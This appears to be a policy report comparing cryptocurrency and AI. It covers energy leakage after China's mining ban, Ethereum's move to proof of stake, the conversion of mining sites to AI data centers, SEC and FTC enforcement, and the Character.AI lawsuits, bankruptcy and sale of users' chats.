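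These hidden miners make more guesses than the legal industry did before the ban, when China made about 70 quintillion a second, or 44% of the network's 160 quintillion. But machines have become roughly four times as efficient. The network used about 81 joules per trillion guesses in May 2021 and about 20 at the end of 2025. Five years after the ban, mining in China therefore needs something like 2.3 GW, perhaps 60% less than the 5.7 GW it needed before. The current figure would be higher if hidden miners use older machines.

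### Measuring the move to the United States

Hash rates show where mining takes place but not how much extra power anyone generated. In *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, George, Han and Salvo (2026) looked for the ban's effect in both countries' electricity records from January 2018 to July 2023.

Electricity use in a mining province changes for many reasons, so the economists used a difference-in-differences comparison:

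effect of the ban = (change in mining places) − (change in other places)

To estimate what would have happened without the ban, the economists compared China's four mining provinces with the other 27, and Texas, Georgia, New York, Kentucky and California with the other 43 mainland US states. They also adjusted for weather, seasons and each place's own trend.

| Average change per month | Each Chinese mining province | Each US mining state |
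|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | -1,170 GWh (-5%) | +416 GWh (+2.4%) |
| Generation from fossil fuels | -953 GWh (-5.5%) | +411 GWh (+4%) |

The four provinces together used 4,679 GWh less a month, equal to 0.59% of China's electricity. They also sent more power to other provinces. New dams in Sichuan and Yunnan explain part of the increase, but Inner Mongolia exported more without a new dam.

In the United States, businesses accounted for all of the increase and household use stayed about the same, as we would expect if industrial mining was the cause.

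Customs records suggest that mining equipment moved abroad. After the ban, China's exports of this equipment to six major mining countries rose by 30% relative to similar electronics, mostly because of shipments to the United States. American mining states imported 32% more of it, relative to similar products. Customs codes don't perfectly separate mining machines from other computers, but the timing and destinations are consistent with miners relocating their equipment. Studies of this kind usually find polluting industries moving from rich countries to poorer ones, but this equipment went mostly from China to the richer United States.

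The economists also compared about 1,250 American fossil-fuel power plants. After the ban, old coal plants in mining states generated 42 GWh a month more than those elsewhere, a difference of about 10%. Newer coal plants and gas plants showed no clear change. Most of the 42 GWh difference arose because utilities in other states were running their old coal plants less and less, while those in mining states largely kept theirs going.

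### How much of the saving leaked away

To combine the two countries, George and colleagues put all 79 provinces and states into one model. They report that electricity use fell by 1,692 GWh a month in each Chinese mining province and rose by 419 GWh in each American mining state:

(419 × 5) ÷ (1,692 × 4) = 2,095 ÷ 6,768 = 31%

The paper's headline claim that relocation undid about a third of the ban's effect comes from that calculation, which contains a mistake. One term in the model (+419 GWh) measures the change in all mining places, Chinese and American. Another (-1,692 GWh) measures how far the Chinese mining provinces departed from that change. Both terms apply to a Chinese mining province, so its electricity use fell by 1,692 − 419 = 1,273 GWh. This is close to the 1,170 GWh that the economists found from Chinese data alone, as it should be. Using 1,273 GWh, leakage is 41%. The same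 correction raises the paper's figure for fossil-fuel generation from 37% to 54%.

| Calculation | Extra use in US mining states (GWh a month) | Saving in Chinese mining provinces (GWh a month) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2,095 | 6,768 | 31% |
| Corrected | 2,095 | 5,092 | 41% |
| Separate estimates for each country | 2,078 | 4,679 | 44% |
| Separate estimates, without California | 1,252 | 4,679 | 27% |

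California's figures look wrong. The state had 8% of American mining at the end of 2021, and the economists found no press reports of large mines there. Yet its estimated increase in electricity use was 759 GWh a month, more than four times the increase in Georgia, which had 31% of American mining. Something other than mining must have pushed up California's use, and may have done so in other states. The coal result doesn't have this problem, because it is the same without California.

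The Chinese estimates have a similar weakness. Inner Mongolia's fall of 2,867 GWh a month equals 3.9 GW, which would be two-thirds of the power used by all Bitcoin mining in China before the ban. Sichuan, a major mining province, shows no fall at all. The economists suggest that miners there hid among small dams and that the province enforced the ban less strictly at first. The average fall of 1,170 GWh also has a standard error of 669, so the true fall could be much smaller or larger.

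The estimated saving for all of China, 4,679 GWh a month, is more believable than the split between provinces. That is about 6.4 GW of continuous use. Bitcoin mining in China used about 5.7 GW before the ban, and China also banned the mining of other coins. The estimate is perhaps a little high, given how many miners came back.

All four percentages leave out mining that moved to other countries. George and colleagues had no monthly electricity consumption data for Kazakhstan, where mining at its peak in October 2021 needed about 2.2 GW at the efficiency of that time, compared with an increase of 2.9 GW in the five American states. Worldwide leakage was therefore probably higher than the American figures, and half is a reasonable guess. Because the prize for mining is fixed, leakage should approach 100% over time, except where miners pay more for power than they did in China and so buy less.

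### Dirtier electricity but lower emissions

de Vries and colleagues came to a different conclusion from that of the economists in Singapore. They estimated that the ban made Bitcoin's electricity dirtier, with emissions of 558 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in August 2021, up 17% from an average of 478 grams in 2020. Miners had lost the hydropower of Sichuan and Yunnan, and some had moved to Kazakhstan's inefficient coal plants. The share of renewable power fell from about 42% to 25%.

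This doesn't mean that emissions rose by 17%, because

emissions = electricity used × emissions per kilowatt-hour

In early July 2021, the network's hash rate was 55% of its May level. If electricity use fell by the same proportion, emissions fell by 36% (0.55 × 1.17 = 0.64), even though each kilowatt-hour produced 17% more emissions. By December, the hash rate had recovered, and emissions would have been 17% higher than before the ban, assuming the machines had not become more efficient.

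There are two reasons to think 17% is too high. The estimate relies on location data from August 2021, when Chinese miners were probably hiding their location behind foreign addresses. It also uses each place's average mix of power plants, which treats a miner in Yunnan as if most of its power came from dams. But George and colleagues found that when mining in Yunnan stopped, dams kept producing and fossil-fuel generation fell by 903 GWh a month. Without the miners, other customers could use the hydropower. Mining in China was therefore dirtier than the averages suggest, and moving it abroad made less difference. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge the limits of averages, which they used because nobody had the detailed location data a better method requires.

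Fossil-fuel generation in China and the United States combined still fell by about 1,850 GWh a month after the correction. The ban very probably reduced the two countries' combined emissions, but whether it reduced emissions worldwide depends a lot on Kazakhstan.

### Ethereum's switch

Ethereum's move from proof of work to proof of stake on 15 September 2022 was a different kind of restriction, because it ended mining on the network everywhere at once. People who want to add blocks to the record now pledge coins as collateral, and the software picks among them at random, with better odds for bigger pledges. Nobody has to guess numbers, so the method uses an estimated 99.95% less energy.

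Miners couldn't escape by moving abroad, but they could reuse their machines. Bitcoin miners need chips built for a single task, known as ASICs. Ethereum's miners mostly used graphics processing units (GPUs), which can also mine other coins, render video or run AI models. George and colleagues found that the hash rates of several smaller coins jumped right after the switch, while Bitcoin's did not change. They added up the increases:

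140 (Ethereum Classic) + 15 (Ravencoin) + 30 (Ergo) + 35 (Litecoin) + 25 (Dogecoin) = 245 trillion guesses per second

Ethereum's own hash rate had been about 830 trillion, so the economists conclude that miners immediately redeployed roughly 30% of its mining power. They warn that this is only an approximation, because a guess takes more work on some networks than on others. The estimate is also probably too high, because it includes increases at Litecoin and Dogecoin, whose miners use ASICs rather than the GPUs that had mined Ethereum. Without those two coins the figure is 22%, and Ethereum Classic, whose puzzle is nearly the same as Ethereum's old one, accounts for 17 percentage points of that.

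The smaller coins also had fixed rewards, which newcomers had to share with existing miners, so few additional machines could mine them profitably. Some owners may have later sold their GPUs to other industries, which these figures would not show. But the switch very likely left most of Ethereum's mining machines with nothing profitable to mine.

### An implausible estimate of the power saved

The economists also tried to measure how much electricity the switch saved in the United States. They compared hourly consumption before and after the switch, which happened at 2:45 in the morning Eastern time, and allowed for weather, holidays and the time of day. They found a drop of 16.6 GWh an hour, or 3.2% of the country's electricity use, when they looked at 30 days on either side, and 6.8 GWh an hour when they looked at a full year on either side.

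A gigawatt-hour per hour is a gigawatt, so we can compare these numbers with estimates based on mining hardware. In August 2021, de Vries and colleagues estimated Bitcoin's worldwide demand at 13.4 GW, about two-thirds of the total for all cryptocurrencies, which leaves 6.7 GW for all other coins. The split comes from older research and may have shifted by September 2022. Still, the lowest estimate for Ethereum in the United States alone is about as large as the worldwide figure for all coins except Bitcoin, and the highest is larger than Bitcoin's worldwide figure. In their paper, the economists compare Ethereum's energy use with that of Paraguay or Ghana, whose average electricity demand is only a few gigawatts.

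The most likely explanation is that Americans use less air conditioning as September goes on, and weather controls may not capture all of that. An overnight change should look about the same if we ignore the days right around it, but when the economists left out three days on each side, the estimated drop grew to 28 GW.

The economists argue that electricity use fell more where there were more Ethereum nodes, the computers that keep copies of its record. The drop was bigger there in absolute terms, but regions with more nodes also use more electricity. As a percentage, consumption fell by 2.9% in the ten grid regions with the most nodes and by 5.8% in the ten with the fewest, which is the opposite of what mining would produce. Among states, it fell by 3.9% in those with the most nodes and by 1.8% in those with the fewest, which fits their argument better.

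Ethereum's switch certainly saved electricity, because mining on the network stopped completely, but this method can't measure how much. The mismatch casts less doubt on the study of China's ban, which had unaffected provinces and states for comparison and whose total for China is close to the hardware-based estimates. It is still a good reason to check any estimate of mining's effect on a whole grid against how much electricity the machines could have used.

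### What can move in AI

Cryptocurrency miners often put their machines in containers so they can leave if the rules change, while AI companies spend heavily on cooling and fiber-optic cables that stay with the building. George and colleagues therefore expect AI to relocate less than mining in the short term. They add that cloud companies can still send tasks to data centers in other states or countries.

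That works only if the other data center has spare chips. If it is already full, the new task displaces an old one, and total electricity use stays the same until someone builds more. When China closed its bitcoin mines, miners elsewhere automatically earned more from each machine. Closing an AI data center also raises the price of computing by making it scarcer, but some customers will respond by using less. An AI ban of the same relative size should therefore push less activity elsewhere than China's did, at least at first.

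Most American restrictions on data centers apply to sites that nobody has built yet, and for those the difference between the industries is much smaller. A developer who meets a local moratorium has lost little except time and can take the project to another county. Leakage could be close to 100%, unless the other county also objects. Kazakhstan attracted miners with cheap power and within months was trying to limit them. Places that still welcome AI developers may likewise turn against them if too many arrive.

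Chinese cryptocurrency miners could save most of their investment by shipping their machines abroad. Owners of existing AI data centers would lose the building, the cooling system and the grid connection if they moved, so they have more reason to stay and fight a restriction in court or in politics.

AI chips are easier to redeploy than mining machines. An ASIC that can't mine Bitcoin is nearly worthless, but a company barred from using its GPUs for one kind of AI can use them for another the same day. A rule against one use of AI would therefore save very little electricity. A limit on grid connections or total power would save more, because it applies whatever the chips are doing.

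### Mining sites become AI sites

Miners are now converting their sites to AI on a large scale, even though no ban is forcing them to, mostly because AI pays better. Bitcoin's price fell from a peak of roughly $126,000 in October 2025 to the low $60,000s by mid-2026, and many older machines no longer earned enough to cover their electricity. Mining companies can't use their mining chips (ASICs) for AI, but they can offer land and a grid connection that an AI company might otherwise wait years to get.

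Listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing, according to Philpot, and some expect to earn most of their 2026 revenue from work other than mining. The mining company Hut 8 had contracts worth $26.6 billion by August, and Core Scientific and TeraWulf had also signed deals worth billions (ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026)). Customers will pay these sums over many years. At an illustrative price of $2 million a year per megawatt for 15 years, $70 billion would pay for about 2,300 MW, about a third of the roughly 7,000 MW that American Bitcoin miners now use. The real figure depends on how long the contracts run and whether the mining company supplies the chips.

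The American hash rate fell by 30 quintillion guesses per second between March and June 2026, equivalent to about 600 MW of mining at average efficiency. Philpot attributes the fall partly to conversions and partly to miners switching off unprofitable machines, so conversions account for only part of the 600 MW. Some conversions start small, like the 14 MW AI facility that Greenidge was considering in New York.

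Converting mining sites to AI doesn't necessarily reduce mining worldwide. By late October, the world's hash rate was close to 1,100 quintillion hashes per second again, about 13% above July (EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026)). Bitcoin's fixed reward attracts new miners when others leave, whether because of a ban or because they can earn more by renting their sites to AI companies. A converted site can therefore raise the world's total electricity use, because it adds AI's use without reducing Bitcoin's by much.

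The neighbors may also end up with a data center that can't shut down as easily as a miner when power is short. A moratorium on new data centers could encourage companies to convert mining sites, because a site with permits and a grid connection becomes more valuable when nobody else can get them.

### No switch like Ethereum's for AI

Ethereum could cut nearly all of its electricity use because its users wanted a record of payments they could trust, and collateral could protect that record as well as computers guessing numbers did. No one can remove the computation from AI in the same way, because it produces the answer the customer is paying for.

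AI companies are reducing the computation each task needs, but their total electricity use has kept rising. If a company halved the computation its models needed, it could use the freed chips to serve more users, run longer tasks or train the next model. It could then redeploy close to 100% of the freed capacity, compared with the 20% to 30% redeployed after Ethereum's switch, when miners had few other coins worth mining.

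Ethereum also had a single network to change. Its founder had planned a move to proof of stake since the launch in 2015, and the developers tested the new system from 2020, but they still delayed the final step several times. AI companies compete with each other, and one that limited its own computation would risk losing customers to the rest. Bitcoin is closer to AI in this respect because its miners have a lot to lose from a change of method. In 2022, de Vries and colleagues called the likelihood that it would abandon proof of work "negligible." Governments that want AI to use less electricity will have to limit the power it gets or make that power more expensive, and accept that some of the work will move elsewhere.

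## Consumer protection enforcement

Regulators acted against cryptocurrency companies on behalf of people who had lost money. AI companies now face claims from regulators, states and families that their products have deceived or injured people.

Neither cryptocurrency nor AI had its own federal law when the complaints began. Without one, an agency argues that an old, broadly worded law covers the new product. The companies dispute this, and judges decide case by case what the law covers. That leaves a lot of uncertainty, and a new administration can drop the cases or bring more. Companies therefore start asking Congress for a statute with fixed and preferably mild rules. Cryptocurrency has been through most of this cycle in the United States, and AI is still in the early part.

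### When a token is a security

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates stocks, bonds and other securities. A company that sells securities to the public usually has to register the sale and publish information about its finances. The law counts "investment contracts" as securities but doesn't define them. In 1946, the Supreme Court set a test in a case about the Howey company, which sold plots of orange grove in Florida and offered to tend the trees. Under the Howey test, a deal is an investment contract if people put money into a common enterprise and expect a profit from the efforts of others.

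In July 2017, the SEC applied this test to tokens (units of cryptocurrency) that a project called the DAO had sold. A start-up that sells tokens to pay for software it promises to build looks a lot like the orange groves, but Bitcoin doesn't, because no company runs it. In June 2018, a senior SEC official gave this reason when announcing that neither Bitcoin nor Ethereum's coin was a security. Bitcoin miners, who faced the special rates and local bans, therefore had little to fear from the SEC.

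The hardest cases involved tokens that a company created and the public then traded. The SEC sued Ripple in 2020 over its token, XRP. In July 2023, Judge Analisa Torres ruled that Ripple had broken the law when it sold XRP directly to institutions, but not when it sold XRP on exchanges, where buyers couldn't know whether their money was going to Ripple. Later that month, Judge Jed Rakoff of the same New York court rejected this distinction in the SEC's case against another token company, Terraform Labs. Six years after the DAO report, companies still couldn't be sure how the law applied to tokens sold on exchanges.

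### The SEC's cases, year by year

Cornerstone Research's *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement* counts the SEC's cases up to 2024, and the firm's *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement Declined in First Year of Atkins Administration* adds 2025.

| Year | New SEC cryptocurrency cases | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18 | SEC official says Bitcoin is not a security |
| 2019 | 19 | SEC publishes guidance on tokens |
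| 2020 | 29 | SEC sues Ripple |
| 2021 | 20 | Gary Gensler becomes chair |
| 2022 | 30 | FTX collapses |
| 2023 | 47 | Judges disagree over sales on exchanges |
| 2024 | 33 | Terraform agrees to pay $4.55 billion |
| 2025 | 13 | New leadership drops seven cases |

The campaign began under Jay Clayton, the SEC's chair for most of President Trump's first term, who brought 70 cases. Gensler, President Biden's chair, brought 125. Two-thirds of Gensler's cases alleged fraud. Most of the other 42 accused a company of selling tokens without registering the sale. These registration cases angered the industry most, because a company could lose one without having lied to anybody. They also divided the SEC. The commissioners unanimously supported half of the cases under Clayton, compared with 37% under Gensler.

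### FTX

FTX was one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, and customers deposited money and coins there to trade. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, let his trading firm, Alameda Research, use billions of dollars of those deposits. When customers rushed to withdraw in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing. Three of his former colleagues pleaded guilty and testified against him. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

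The central charge in the best-known cryptocurrency prosecution was wire fraud, which means lying to people over electronic communications to get their money. The jury could convict on that charge without deciding whether any token was a security. The prosecution therefore did not require a broader reading of existing law, and it would have succeeded even if the SEC had lost every registration case.

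FTX's collapse probably contributed to the rise in SEC cases from 30 to 47 in 2023, but it wasn't the only cause. The SEC had announced a larger cryptocurrency enforcement unit in May 2022, six months before the collapse. In 2024 it brought three further cases connected to FTX, against an audit firm, a firm that ran anti-money-laundering programs and a former investment adviser.

Most people who lose money to cryptocurrency fraud are not customers of a failed exchange. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, reported in June 2022 that more than 46,000 people had lost over $1 billion in cryptocurrency to scams since the start of 2021. Reported losses were about $1.4 billion in both 2023 and 2024. These totals cover frauds in which the victim paid in cryptocurrency, often for a fake investment. The criminals may be abroad and don't register with anyone,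 so suing an American exchange does little to stop them. Losses held steady while the SEC was bringing the most cases, which suggests that the SEC was mostly working on a different problem, though it doesn't prove that those cases were useless.

### The retreat of 2025

Trump returned to office in January 2025, after an election in which cryptocurrency companies spent heavily. The SEC created a crypto task force the same month and criticized its previous leadership for regulating "retroactively and reactively," as Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Mid-Year Update* (2025) reports. In February, the SEC replaced the enforcement unit with one that had fewer lawyers working on cryptocurrency. It also dropped its cases against Coinbase and Binance, two of the largest exchanges.

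Gensler brought five of the 13 cases in 2025 during his last weeks. The other eight came under the new chair, Paul Atkins, and all alleged fraud. Covington's *SEC Focused on Fraud as Actions Markedly Declined in 2025* (2025) describes an agency concentrating on flagrant fraud and individual wrongdoers. That describes the mix of cases accurately, but the number of cryptocurrency cases alleging fraud also fell, from 24 in 2024 to at most 13 in 2025, counting all five of Gensler's.

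The SEC began 313 new cases of all kinds in fiscal year 2025, 27% fewer than the year before. Cryptocurrency cases fell by 60%. Cryptocurrency penalties fell by 97%, from $4.98 billion to $142 million, but most of that drop came from a single company, Terraform, which accounted for $4.55 billion of the 2024 total. Without Terraform, penalties fell by about two-thirds.

### One statute passed and one stuck in the Senate

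Stablecoins are tokens that are supposed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Terraform's stablecoin had no dollar reserves and became almost worthless in May 2022. The GENIUS Act, which Trump signed in July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to hold a dollar in cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for every dollar of coins they issue. Issuers must publish their reserves every month, and if one fails, its coin holders have a claim on those reserves ahead of other creditors. Under the law, stablecoins from approved issuers aren't securities, which settles the Howey question for them.

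For all other tokens, the industry wants the Clarity Act, which would divide oversight between the SEC and the far smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), with the CFTC getting most of it. Critics call the bill a way to escape strict supervision, but the industry denies this, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026).

The House passed a version of the Clarity Act in 2025. On September 15, 2026, the bill got 49 of the 60 Senate votes it needed to advance. All the Democrats and four Republicans voted against it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*. A main obstacle was whether public officials, including Trump, should be able to profit from cryptocurrency, a question that had little to do with how tokens work. Roll Call's *Crypto bill in limbo as stakeholders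 ramp up recess efforts* (2026) reported in August that senators were stuck on it. A week before the vote, Republican Senator Thom Tillis predicted that the bill would fail unless the White House compromised on this point (Everett, 2026, *Senate Republicans say crypto bill likely to fail*).

The CLARITY Act dies if the Senate doesn't pass it by January 3, 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, considers passage unlikely and reports that House Democrats are discussing a broader bill focused on investors' rights. Even a study co-produced by Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, rates passage by then as possible but unlikely (Bulusu, 2026, *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process*).

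Until Congress acts, most of the industry's relief depends on who runs the SEC. The agency dismissed its case against Coinbase with prejudice, so it can't bring the same claims again, but a future chair could sue over what Coinbase has done since.

### What enforcement did to cryptocurrency

The industry and its regulators give very different accounts of this history. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner who dissented from many of the cases, argued in 2024 that the agency had left companies guessing for years, and that "the bold were punished, and the timid never even tried." Coinbase's vice chair, Ryan VanGrack, told NPR that even people who hate cryptocurrency should want it regulated. Gensler answered that the rules already existed and that he had continued his Republican predecessor's work. His enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, thought the companies wanted "a different set of rules"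 from everyone else's.

The court record supports each of them in part. A jury unanimously found Terraform liable for fraud, and Torres ordered Ripple to pay over $125 million for its sales to institutions. But the disagreement between Torres and Rakoff shows that the law was unclear, at least for tokens sold on exchanges. The industry wanted a particular regulator as well as clear rules, so its request for clarity was less disinterested than VanGrack suggested.

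The industry survived enforcement. In January 2024, while still suing exchanges, the SEC approved 11 investment products that hold Bitcoin. A federal appeals court had earlier found the agency's reasons for refusing one such product inadequate. The two most notorious companies, FTX and Terraform, had failed before the SEC sued them, so enforcement punished their managers but came too late to prevent the losses.

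Enforcement probably prevented some cryptocurrency fraud. The SEC brought more than 80 fraud cases under Gensler, and some of those defendants would otherwise have found new victims. Nobody has a good measure of how many, and the FTC's loss figures show no improvement.

There is a stronger case that enforcement helped bring about cryptocurrency's legalization, though so far only for stablecoins. The registration cases gave companies that had a lot to lose a reason to seek a statute, and the GENIUS Act's reserve requirement directly addresses what went wrong at Terraform. But the companies' election spending and a sympathetic president also helped, and we can't tell whether Congress would have passed the same law without the lawsuits.

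### Federal cases about AI

AI companies mostly deal with the FTC, which enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices in nearly every kind of business. In September 2024, the FTC announced cases against five companies under the name Operation AI Comply. Four of the cases required no new legal theory. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* notes that FTC staff regarded three of them as old-fashioned business-opportunity schemes. In the fourth, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 after advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it was as good as a human lawyer.

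The fifth case was against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of them. The FTC accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive people. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any service that writes reviews.

The FTC canceled that settlement on December 22, 2025 (Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025)). Its reasons, in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, are mainly legal. A supplier can be liable for its customers' deception in at least three situations:

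- It gives them deceptive marketing material.
- Its product is deceptive by nature.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that they will use the product to deceive.

The FTC concluded that none of them applied. Rytr hadn't written any marketing material, its tool could produce an honest first draft for a customer to edit, and the original complaint never alleged that anyone had published a false review. The FTC also found no facts to support a likelihood of substantial injury, which is required for a practice to count as unfair.

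This reasoning is strong, because the original case did lack evidence of harm. The political background is less reassuring for anyone who wants strict enforcement. The White House's AI Action Plan had told the FTC to review all its old orders and seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation," and Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls the Rytr decision the first result of that review. But the FTC called the burden undue because it had found no violation, so the decision doesn't imply that a well-supported order would also be set aside. The FTC also promised to keep pursuing companies that mislead customers about their AI, citing DoNotPay.

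In April 2025, under its new leadership, the Federal Trade Commission accused the company Workado of advertising an AI-text detector as 98% accurate when tests put its accuracy at 53%. That September, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots as companions.

Dissents at the FTC and SEC were a useful warning of reversal, because an order passed over the objections of the other party's commissioners is more likely to be overturned when that party takes over. Andrew Ferguson opposed the FTC's Rytr case as a commissioner and canceled the settlement as chairman. At the SEC, Peirce went from dissenting to leading the agency's crypto task force. By contrast, all five FTC commissioners had supported the DoNotPay case.

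Securities law also fits AI better than it fitted cryptocurrency. Shares in an AI company are clearly securities, so a founder who lies to investors about AI commits ordinary fraud. In March 2024, the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they didn't. In April 2025, under Trump, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising over $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines did it by hand. Such cases target false claims about AI rather than the technology itself, so honest AI companies have little reason to object to them.

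### Lawsuits over harm to minors

The AI cases that test the limits of existing law are product liability suits brought by families. Under product liability law, a manufacturer has to pay for injuries that a defective design causes. Courts developed this law for physical goods such as cars and power tools. AI companies argue that a chatbot's answers are constitutionally protected speech and that software isn't a product.

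Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbots' output was protected speech.

This ruling was AI's closest equivalent to the early Howey rulings, but it came from one trial judge at a preliminary stage. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeals court will review it. The parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in August 2025 and other families followed, so other courts still have to answer the same question.

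Kentucky also sued Character.AI in January 2026 under the state's consumer protection law. California had already passed a statute on companion chatbots, which requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and lets injured users sue. Garcia campaigned for that law. Cryptocurrency companies had asked for the stablecoin statute, whereas the first dedicated rules for AI companions came partly from people suing the industry.

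### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021, and investors valued it at $1 billion two years later. Its users talk to chatbots that play characters, many of them created by other users. After the first lawsuits, the company barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with the chatbots.

The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, and set out to sell its assets (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026)). Two days later, a large group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues." Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes this as notice that they might object later, not yet an objection.

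The most sensitive asset was the record of users' conversations. American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data when a company's privacy policy forbids it. The court has to appoint an independent privacy ombudsman and hold a hearing, and it can't approve the sale if someone shows that it would break another law. The states could therefore affect the outcome without first winning a case against the company.

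On November 16, an investment vehicle named Smirks and Pangs signed an agreement to buy Character.ai for $10 million. The deal depended on a court order allowing the transfer of users' chats without their further consent (Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). Attorneys general from 39 states and Washington, DC, set nine conditions for the sale, and the 48-page draft contract included none of them (Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

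Two more states then joined the protest. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the attorneys general argued Character.AI had promised users never to sell their data, and that the chats for sale included those of 2.1 million minors. The buyer had existed for one day when the company picked it. Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, said children had trusted the chatbots with their "innermost thoughts and deepest fears" (Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

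Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. It gets the brand, the apps, the AI models and 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The full bid works out to about $1.50 per account. Disney is paying a separate $20 million for a license to some of the technology and for certain legal claims that Character.ai owns. Character.ai says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the platform will keep operating and that its new owner is committed to upholding its safety standards.

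State regulators were still objecting after Character.AI's bankruptcy auction, according to The News International. On December 7 and 8, the court will consider whether to approve the sales (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*).

Lawsuits over children's safety surely hurt the company, but running chatbots for 20 million people a month is also expensive, and the company had turned away some of its keenest users when it restricted minors. We can't tell how much each of these contributed to its failure. The product looks set to survive under a new owner, and buyers in bankruptcy sales usually don't take on most of the old legal claims.

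### Who can still sue

Financial losses are easier to repay than most of the harms that AI plaintiffs allege. FTX's bankruptcy managers recovered enough to repay most customers the dollar value their accounts had in November 2022, though many would have had more if they had kept their coins. A settlement cannot undo a child's death or make a conversation private again after it has been sold. Cryptocurrency companies could also argue that their customers had knowingly taken a financial risk, but that argument is much weaker for an AI company whose user is 14.

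The two industries also face different plaintiffs, which affects how much a friendly president can help each one. The SEC was cryptocurrency's most powerful opponent, so the industry's position improved enormously when the agency changed its policy. Oregon still sued Coinbase in April 2025, and the state's attorney general said that states had to fill the gap federal regulators were leaving. But most states did not bring similar suits against the big exchanges.

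Federal regulators have been much less important in the cases about chatbots and children. Families sue under state law, and attorneys general sue under their states' consumer protection statutes. The FTC can cancel its own orders, as it did with Rytr, but it can't withdraw Kentucky's complaint or settle a family's claim. A federal retreat should therefore protect AI companies less than it protected cryptocurrency companies, at least from claims of this kind.

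Bankruptcy protects a company better against private plaintiffs than against states. It pauses private lawsuits and puts the families who are suing in line with other creditors. States can generally keep enforcing their laws, though their ability to collect money is limited. Smaller AI companies may end up in bankruptcy. The largest ones can afford to pay, since the SEC's record $4.98 billion in cryptocurrency penalties is only a little over 1% of what five technology companies invested in 2025. They have more to fear from a ruling that chatbots are products, because it could require them to change how their models talk to every young user.

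Congress could stop many of these lawsuits by preempting the state laws behind them. The attorneys general who objected to the Character.AI sale came from 41 states and both parties, and included Republicans from Florida, Georgia and Kentucky.

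## Perceived usefulness and public opinion

The most common reason to expect AI to avoid a backlash like cryptocurrency's is that people use AI. Most Americans have never owned bitcoin, so a nearby mine doesn't benefit them, while AI helps them look things up and finish their work. According to this argument, if they like the product, they will tolerate the data centers.

George Kaloudis's CoinDesk column *Why AI's Energy Use Isn't Demonized Like Bitcoin's* (2024) tried to explain why journalists who compared Bitcoin's electricity use to that of whole countries rarely did the same for AI. Kaloudis thought ordinary people worried less about AI's energy use because its usefulness was obvious to them. He also thought that big technology companies were good at public relations, and that people afraid of losing their jobs to AI, or of AI taking over the world, were too preoccupied to worry about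 electricity. He expected it would be a while before energy use became a main argument against AI.

Kaloudis was right that many people found AI useful, and many more use it now, but they haven't become more willing to live near a data center.

### Use and trust

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans five times since 2021 whether they have ever "invested in, traded, or used a cryptocurrency". The share who say they have has barely changed. This question counts anyone who ever bought a coin, so it overstates current use. The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026) measures only use in the past year and gives lower figures, with a dip to 7% in 2023. Only 2% of adults used cryptocurrency to pay for something or send money.

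AI use is much higher than cryptocurrency use and has grown fast, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and the *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago.

| Share of US adults who | Earlier survey | Latest survey | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have ever invested in, traded or used cryptocurrency | 16% (September 2021) | 19% (January 2026) | Pew Research Center |
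| Held or used cryptocurrency in the past year | 12% (2021) | 10% (2025) | Federal Reserve |
| Use AI chatbots | 33% (2024) | 49% (February 2026) | Pew Research Center |
| Use ChatGPT | 18% (2023) | 44% (February 2026) | Pew Research Center |
| Use AI for personal activities | 49% (April 2025) | 62% (November 2025) | NORC |

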